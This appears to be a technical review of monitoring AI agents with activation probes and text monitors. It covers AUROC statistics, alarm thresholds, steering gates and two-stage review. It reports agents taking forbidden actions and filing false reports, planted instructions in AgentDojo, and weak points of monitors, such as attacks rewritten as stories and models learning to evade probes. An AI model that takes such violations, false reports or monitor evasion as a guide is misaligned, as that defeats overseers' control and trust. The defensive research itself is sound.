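Confident unsafe actions are rare, so random variation can easily hide a signal. Fayyazi and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil on the meaning of the AUROC, which is also the source of a widely used formula for its standard error. With m unsafe and n safe cases and an AUROC of A, the formula is

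SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) }

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ is the estimated chance that two random unsafe cases both score above one random safe case, and Q₂ is the estimated chance that one random unsafe case scores above two random safe ones.

For a probe with a true AUROC of 0.65, tested on 10 unsafe cases and 200 safe ones, A² is 0.4225, Q₁ is 0.4815 and Q₂ is 0.5121. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.2275, 9 × 0.0590 = 0.531, and 199 × 0.0896 = 17.83, which add up to 18.59. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.0093, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.096. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.65, from 0.46 to 0.84.

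The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of unsafe cases, always with 200 safe ones. The last two columns use the same formula to estimate how often a study would detect the signal and how wide the interval around 0.5 would be if there were no signal.

| Unsafe cases | Standard error at 0.65 | 95% interval around 0.65 | Chance of detecting the signal | 95% interval around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
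| 10 | 0.096 | 0.46–0.84 | about 35% | 0.32–0.68 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 0.51–0.79 | about 60% | 0.37–0.63 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.58–0.72 | about 99% | 0.43–0.57 |

With 10 unsafe cases, about two out of three studies would miss a real signal of this size. Collecting more safe cases would barely help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 10 unsafe cases. Even with unlimited safe cases, the interval would still run from 0.46 to 0.84 after rounding.

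In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, 40 unsafe and 760 safe actions passed the confidence filter. The interval around 0.65 would run from 0.56 to 0.74, which is narrow enough to detect the signal but too wide to show whether it is barely useful or fairly good. With real agents, collecting even 40 confident unsafe actions may take many more runs. Qwen3.8 committed a violation in 2% of CAPE-Bench episodes after reading the decisive fact, so collecting 100 violations would take about 5,000 such episodes. Collecting 100 confident violations would take about 10,000 if only half of the violations are confident.

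The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Ten violations in the same scenario with different random seeds provide less information than ten in different scenarios. A common rule of thumb for estimating the effective number of cases is to divide the actual number by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of cases per scenario and r is their correlation. With 100 violations in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 27. Fayyazi and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenarios to calculate their intervals.

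### What a null result must rule out

A null counts against reading harm from activations only if the researcher has excluded the other explanations:

- **The fact was missing.** The researcher should inspect the exact input at the moment of reading, after any trimming of old messages or screenshots, and confirm that the deciding fact is there.
- **The model had not connected the fact to the action.** The researcher can copy the agent's state just before the action and ask whether the action is allowed. Since the question may itself prompt the connection, the agent's own reasoning before the action needs checking too. If the agents had made no connection, the null says nothing about knowing violations.
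- **The agent had not yet decided.** Repeated runs from the same point show how often the agent goes on to act unsafely. If the outcome still varies widely, the probe should also read later, after the reasoning and before the command.
- **The probe read the wrong place.** The test should cover several layers and several ways of combining tokens, all chosen on development data.
- **The probe had the wrong form or training.** A small nonlinear probe should fail too, and so should a probe trained on the same contrast as the test. The researcher should also show that the method can detect a signal known to be present, such as a fact planted in the context.
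- **The labels were wrong.** A second method should check a sample of the actions labelled safe as well as those labelled unsafe.
- **The test was too small.** The researcher should decide in advance on the smallest useful AUROC among confident actions, and the upper end of the interval should fall below it. If that value is 0.60 and the measured AUROC is 0.5, 20 independent unsafe cases with 200 safe ones are too few, because the interval reaches 0.63. With 100 unsafe cases it stops at 0.57.

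## Using the signal to stop or review actions

To stop unsafe actions using a probe that ranks confident unsafe actions above confident safe ones, the operator has to choose the score that triggers an alarm and decide what the software does with a flagged action. A poor choice in either case can make the probe ineffective, even if it ranks actions well.

### From a ranking to an alarm

Take 10,000 confident actions, of which 1% are unsafe. A monitor that catches 90% of the unsafe actions and raises false alarms on 10% of the safe ones will flag 90 of the 100 unsafe actions and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. Of these 1,080 flags, only 90, or 8.3%, are right. In general, if π is the share of actions that are unsafe, the share of flags that are right is

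π · (catch rate) / [π · (catch rate) + (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate)]

If only 0.1% of actions are unsafe, the same monitor raises 1,008 flags, of which 9 are correct. If 1% of actions are unsafe, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be correct.

AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low rates. Suppose probe A scores 60% of unsafe actions above every safe one and ranks the rest randomly among the safe actions. Probe B scores 60% of safe actions below every unsafe one and ranks the rest randomly among the unsafe actions. Both have an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

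| False-alarm rate | Unsafe actions caught by A | Unsafe actions caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

Real monitors with similar AUROCs can also differ in how much they catch at the same false-alarm rate. Fayyazi and colleagues had two language-model monitors predict which CAPE-Bench agents would file a false report. Their AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.68, but at a 10% false-alarm rate one caught 29% of the false reports and the other 11%.

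False alarms also add up over a run. If an agent takes 20 safe actions and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 88% of runs will have at least one. If the chance is 1% per action, 18% of runs will.

### Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

To choose a threshold τ, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates on their validation data:

loss(τ) = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ

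Here eᵢ is the error rate on one kind of prompt and wᵢ is its weight. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks had 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions had 2. Ordinary prompts are by far the most common, so even a small false-alarm rate on them would affect many users. A company with a database agent would similarly have to decide how many harmless deletions it would accept delaying for each forbidden one it stops.

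Fayyazi and colleagues used a simpler rule, setting the threshold at the 90th percentile of the probe's scores on authorized critical actions to aim for 10% false alarms. A sample percentile doesn't guarantee that rate on new actions, and they suggest conformal calibration as a next step. The operator would sort the scores of n safe actions from lowest to highest and use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. A new safe action's score would then exceed the threshold with probability at most α. With 200 safe actions and α = 1%, the threshold is the 199th score, the second highest.

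That guarantee holds only if new safe actions resemble the old ones, and thresholds often drift because the new actions differ. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. One probe raised false alarms on 1.1% of the short harmless prompts and 82% of the long ones. The probe adds up 20 scores, each the highest that any token in the prompt reaches, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high-scoring token. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off the alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would do so 1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt almost always.

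A linear probe that averages over all tokens had the opposite problem on long prompts. Its false-alarm rate was only 0.5%, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in them. The most stable design took a weighted average over each window of ten neighbouring tokens and used the highest average. Its false-alarm rate was 0.7% on short prompts and 1.2% on long ones, and it missed 3% of long attacks. An agent's context grows with every step, so a threshold that works early in a run could fail later.

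### Gating in CAPE-Bench

A gate is a rule that allows an action or intervenes, depending on a score. Fayyazi and colleagues built one from their pre-call probe, which had predicted violations well but no better than text monitors. When the probe's score exceeded a threshold, the software discarded the agent's step and had the model rewrite it with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations as the model writes.

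To find that vector, the researchers restarted agents several times from the same point. They averaged the activations over continuations without a violation and subtracted the average over continuations with one. Both groups started from the same text, so the difference reflects what the agent did next and depends little on the task. They averaged these differences over many starting points, then used development data to choose a push strong enough to reduce violations without disrupting much authorized work.

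The researchers tested the gate by restarting agents just before a recorded violation, once with the gate and once without, using the same random seed. They also restarted agents just before authorized critical actions to measure how much legitimate work the gate disrupted.

Gating a single step mostly delayed violations. It cut Gemma-4's violation rate at that step from 0.41 to 0.055, preventing 71 violations and adding none, but 70% of the prevented violations returned within six more turns. The agent still had the same goal, and its context still contained the same forbidden way to reach it. In a one-step test, these delayed violations would have counted as prevented.

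Gating every action worked better, but repeated false alarms prevented some legitimate work. Gemma completed 94% of its authorized tasks with this gate and 100% without it. The researchers therefore tried a third policy, which steers the agent at the first flag in an episode and sends each action flagged after that to an approver.

| Model | Violations, one step gated | Violations, every action gated | Violations, steer once and then ask | Authorized tasks completed, steer once and then ask |
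|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 0.41 → 0.055 | 0.68 → 0.15 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 0.995 → 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.27 → 0.04 | 0.41 → 0.05 | 0.41 → 0.07 | 0.955 → 0.95 |
| Muse | 0.175 → 0.095 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.20 | 1.00 → 0.995 |
| gpt-oss | 0.685 → 0.51 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.78 → 0.60 | 0.93 → 0.935 |

Each cell gives the rate without the policy, then the rate with it. The first column covers only the restarted step, and the others also cover later turns. These rates are much higher than in ordinary episodes because every test began at a point where the agent had already committed one violation.

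The third policy cut Gemma's violations from 0.70 to 0.09 while the agent completed all of its authorized tasks. It reduced gpt-oss's violations much less, although the probe flags at least 84% of violations in every model. A likely reason is that gpt-oss often committed violations even when steered, and the software runs the steered step without checking it again. Asking the approver at the first flag might have stopped more of these violations, but it would also have meant more requests.

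The probe's main benefit was less disruption to authorized work. When the researchers steered every restarted step, the rate of progress on authorized work at that step fell from 89% to 58.5% for Gemma and from 84% to 35% for Qwen. When they used the probe's score to decide which steps to steer, the rates were 81.5% for Gemma and 80% for Qwen.

The approver in these tests was a simulation that applied each scenario's actual permission rule, so it judged permission better than a busy employee might. It would stop every violation if the software sent it every action, so the number of requests matters as much as the number of violations. Gemma averaged 0.12 requests per authorized episode, and Muse averaged 0.51. A language model used as the approver agreed with the simulation on only 61% of 521 requests. It approved nothing harmful but refused 139 actions that the simulation had allowed. When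 it could refer unclear cases to a person, it referred about a quarter of the requests, and the results, estimated from logged requests rather than live episodes, stayed close to the simulation's.

### Where interventions carry over and where they fail

The gate did not reduce violations on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. gpt-oss broke the airline's rules in 14.2% of episodes without the gate and 15.0% with it, and the gate intervened in only 1.7% of steps that used a tool. This fits the finding that these agents had mostly not worked out that the changes were forbidden, which left the probe little to detect. Fayyazi and colleagues tried a different gate for violations where the agent lacks the deciding fact. This gate also looks up the fact before the agent acts. It cut gpt-oss's violations from 13.7% to 4.2% in a live test, but task success fell by 4.6 points, which exceeded the limit the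 researchers had set.

On AgentDojo, where the original probe had missed most planted instructions, the researchers built a gate from the refitted probe. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it flagged 88% to 89% of the calls that followed a planted instruction. They applied the gate to every action on 68 new tasks without changing the steering vector. The share of successful attacks fell from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss, with little change in performance when there was no attack. The system prevented a smaller share of attacks than it detected, partly because steering left the action unchanged in 21% to 27% of the steps where the gate intervened.

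*PRISM* examined how well steering carries over to other languages and larger models. Its test requests asked for harmful tool calls, such as excluding job applicants from low-income neighbourhoods, and its software recorded the proposed calls without running them. To find a steering direction, the researchers weighted each request's activations by its rate of unsafe responses minus the average rate. If the average was 25%, a request with 50% unsafe responses had a weight of +0.25 and one with none had −0.25. Subtracting the resulting direction should reduce unsafe calls, and adding it should increase them.

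Directions from one language nearly always worked in the others, but often less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting a direction cut the rate of unsafe calls by 44 percentage points in the language it came from and by 20 points on average in other languages. Directions from other languages worked especially poorly on Hindi requests, lowering the unsafe-call rate by only 5 points, compared with 40 for the direction built from Hindi.

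The researchers also used a linear map, fitted on harmless requests, to convert directions from small models for use in larger ones. Subtracting the converted direction lowered the rate by 35 points in Llama-3.1-70B but only 8 in Ministral-3-14B. The Llama reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which of three language models judged the calls.

In a separate benchmark that ran simulated tools, steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of unsafe runs from 59.5% to 41.5%. The reduction for Ministral-3-8B was not statistically significant. Steering can make an agent safer but still leave many runs unsafe, so it can't replace a check on the command itself.

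*PRISM* also offers a possible way around the shortage of unsafe examples. It labelled requests by how a compressed copy of each model behaved. For two of the three models, the copy misbehaved more often than the original. Directions built from these labels had similar effects to directions built from the original model's behaviour.

### What a successful gate proves

A high AUROC on recorded actions shows only a correlation, not whether acting on the score would prevent violations. The CAPE-Bench restarts settle that question for these agents, because the two runs in each pair differed only in the gate. They also show that the steering vector affects whether an agent commits a violation, but they don't establish that the probe detects harm, because the researchers built the probe and the steering vector by different methods. When the researchers applied similar methods to false reports,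 the direction that best predicted them was almost perpendicular to the one that reduced them, and steering along the predictive direction did not help.

Another reason for caution is that a vector can greatly change unsafe behaviour without representing it. In *PRISM*, adding the converted direction to Llama-3.1-70B raised the rate of unsafe calls by 27.5 points. In a control, a direction built in the same model from shuffled labels raised it by 46.5 points, although random directions had almost no effect. The shuffled-label direction could have captured which requests led to unsafe calls only by accident.

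Success at blocking violations is even weaker evidence of what a probe detects, since a gate that blocks every action prevents every violation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a gate's success depends on the content of its warnings in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Their guardrails used written forecasts instead of activations, so the results apply to probes only by analogy. Before an action ran, a language model predicted the action's consequences and any rules it would break. In one setup, the agent could choose whether to consult this forecast. In the other, a gate used the forecast to decide whether to block the action, and the agent had to revise any action it blocked.

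With Qwen3.5-27B on digital office tasks, the blocking gate raised the safety score, which rates staying within limits from 0 to 100, from 76.8 to 85.1. The task-completion score was 82.4. Replacing the forecasts with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered the completion score by 10.5. Inverting the forecasts produced a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. Much of the apparent safety can therefore come from obstructing the agent.

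CAPE-Bench guards against this mistake by measuring whether the agent completes authorized tasks. Gemma completed all of them with the gate in place, so either the probe or the approver must have distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones. However, a gate based on a text monitor did about as well as the probe's on a single step. At the same target false-alarm rate, only the probe's gate prevented the violation at 16 restart points, and only the text monitor's did at 20. The experiment supports using a monitor before each action, but it provides no evidence that the activations contained a warning missing from the text.

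Tighter control didn't always make agents safer in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, either. The blocking gate raised the safety score on office tasks for all four models tested, but on simulated household tasks it raised the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful for one model and lowered it for the other three. Only offering agents the forecasts was less effective. Agents often changed their actions after consulting a forecast, but safety improved in at most 20% of cases by the researchers' measures. Operators should therefore be wary of passing a probe's alarm to the agent as advice, especially since telling models to recheck corrupted arithmetic didn't correct any answers.

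### Monitors built for production

The misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, based on work by Kramár and colleagues, are the clearest example of activation monitoring outside the laboratory. The probes in that study screen users' prompts, not an agent's actions, and the researchers leave monitoring the model's output to future work.

The selected probe design missed 9% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, missed 9%, 14% and 21% of the same attacks, respectively. A probe good enough for production can still be easy for a determined attacker to avoid. Fayyazi and colleagues did not test agents trained to evade their probe, and they cite evidence that models can learn to evade such monitors.

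The probes that McKenzie and colleagues built to detect high-stakes conversations could also be used to screen large volumes of text. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved its performance. A company moving a probe to a new database may therefore not need thousands of new examples, but it would need some that include forbidden actions.

### The cost of reading the text instead

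Text monitors often match probes in accuracy, so the main advantage of probes is speed. In CAPE-Bench, the probe's score took 9 to 19 microseconds to compute on an ordinary processor. Getting the activations required an extra pass through the model in the researchers' setup, for a total of 32 to 97 milliseconds. The text monitor took 33 seconds per action, longer than the agents took to write their own steps. Checking 20 actions would therefore take 11 minutes with the text monitor and at most 2 seconds with the probe.

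That text monitor was a 27-billion-parameter model that wrote about 1,800 tokens, mostly reasoning, for each check. It used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own step and, by the researchers' count, about a billion times as much as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues report a ratio of about a million for their monitors, and Kramár and colleagues report more than 10,000. The ratios differ partly because each team compared its probe with a different monitor. The probe's computation is negligible in all three comparisons, so an operator mainly needs to know how much computation a good enough text monitor requires.

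Probes also require access to the model's activations, which a company renting a closed model doesn't have. Fayyazi and colleagues tried to get around this by having an open model read closed agents' transcripts and scoring the open model's activations. This separated forbidden changes from permitted ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, not significantly better than chance.

### Two-stage review

An operator can combine the two kinds of monitor in a two-stage review, where a probe scores every action and sends only some of them to a slower check, such as a language model or a person. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Prompts scoring below the lower one passed, prompts above the upper one counted as attacks, and a language model judged those in between. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either monitor alone. With fewer referrals, the combination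 still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty intervals are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

In the example above, the second check would run only on the 1,080 actions that the probe flagged out of 10,000 confident ones. Suppose it catches 90% of the unsafe actions among them and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, regardless of the probe's score. It would then flag 81 unsafe actions and about 50 safe ones, so 62% of the final flags would be correct, up from 8.3% with the probe alone. At 33 seconds each, the checks would take about 10 hours of computing time, compared with 92 hours for all 10,000 actions.

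The improvement depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the same features caused errors in both, and the second monitor also flagged half of the probe's 990 false alarms, only 14% of the final flags would be correct. The second monitor can't recover the 10 unsafe actions that the probe missed, so the probe's threshold should be set to miss few unsafe actions, even if that means more checks.

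Which cases to send for a slower check by a language model depends on how common unsafe actions are. McKenzie and colleagues had the best results when they sent the cases nearest the median probe score to a language model and averaged the two scores. Half of the cases in their test data were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the two groups. If only 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, the median action is almost certainly safe, and the language model should check the actions with the highest probe scores instead.

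### Gates and confident actions

None of these experiments tested its monitor or intervention on confident actions alone, where a threshold set on all actions could behave differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, a threshold that flags 10% of the 900 safe ones raises 90 false alarms. If 70 of these fall on low-confidence decisions, the other 20 fall on the 760 confident safe decisions, a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. The probe might then miss confident unsafe actions that a lower threshold would catch with an acceptable number of false alarms. An operator who already filters by confidence should set the probe's threshold on the actions that pass the filter.

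Steering may also be less effective against confident actions. The CAPE-Bench researchers restarted Gemma without the gate, just before steps where it had committed a violation. It violated again at the same step in only 41% of restarts, and within the next 12 turns in 70%, so chance played a large part in what it did at many of these points. An agent confident enough to repeat the same forbidden action in every rerun may be harder to steer away from it, and the published averages do not separate such cases from those that depend more on chance.
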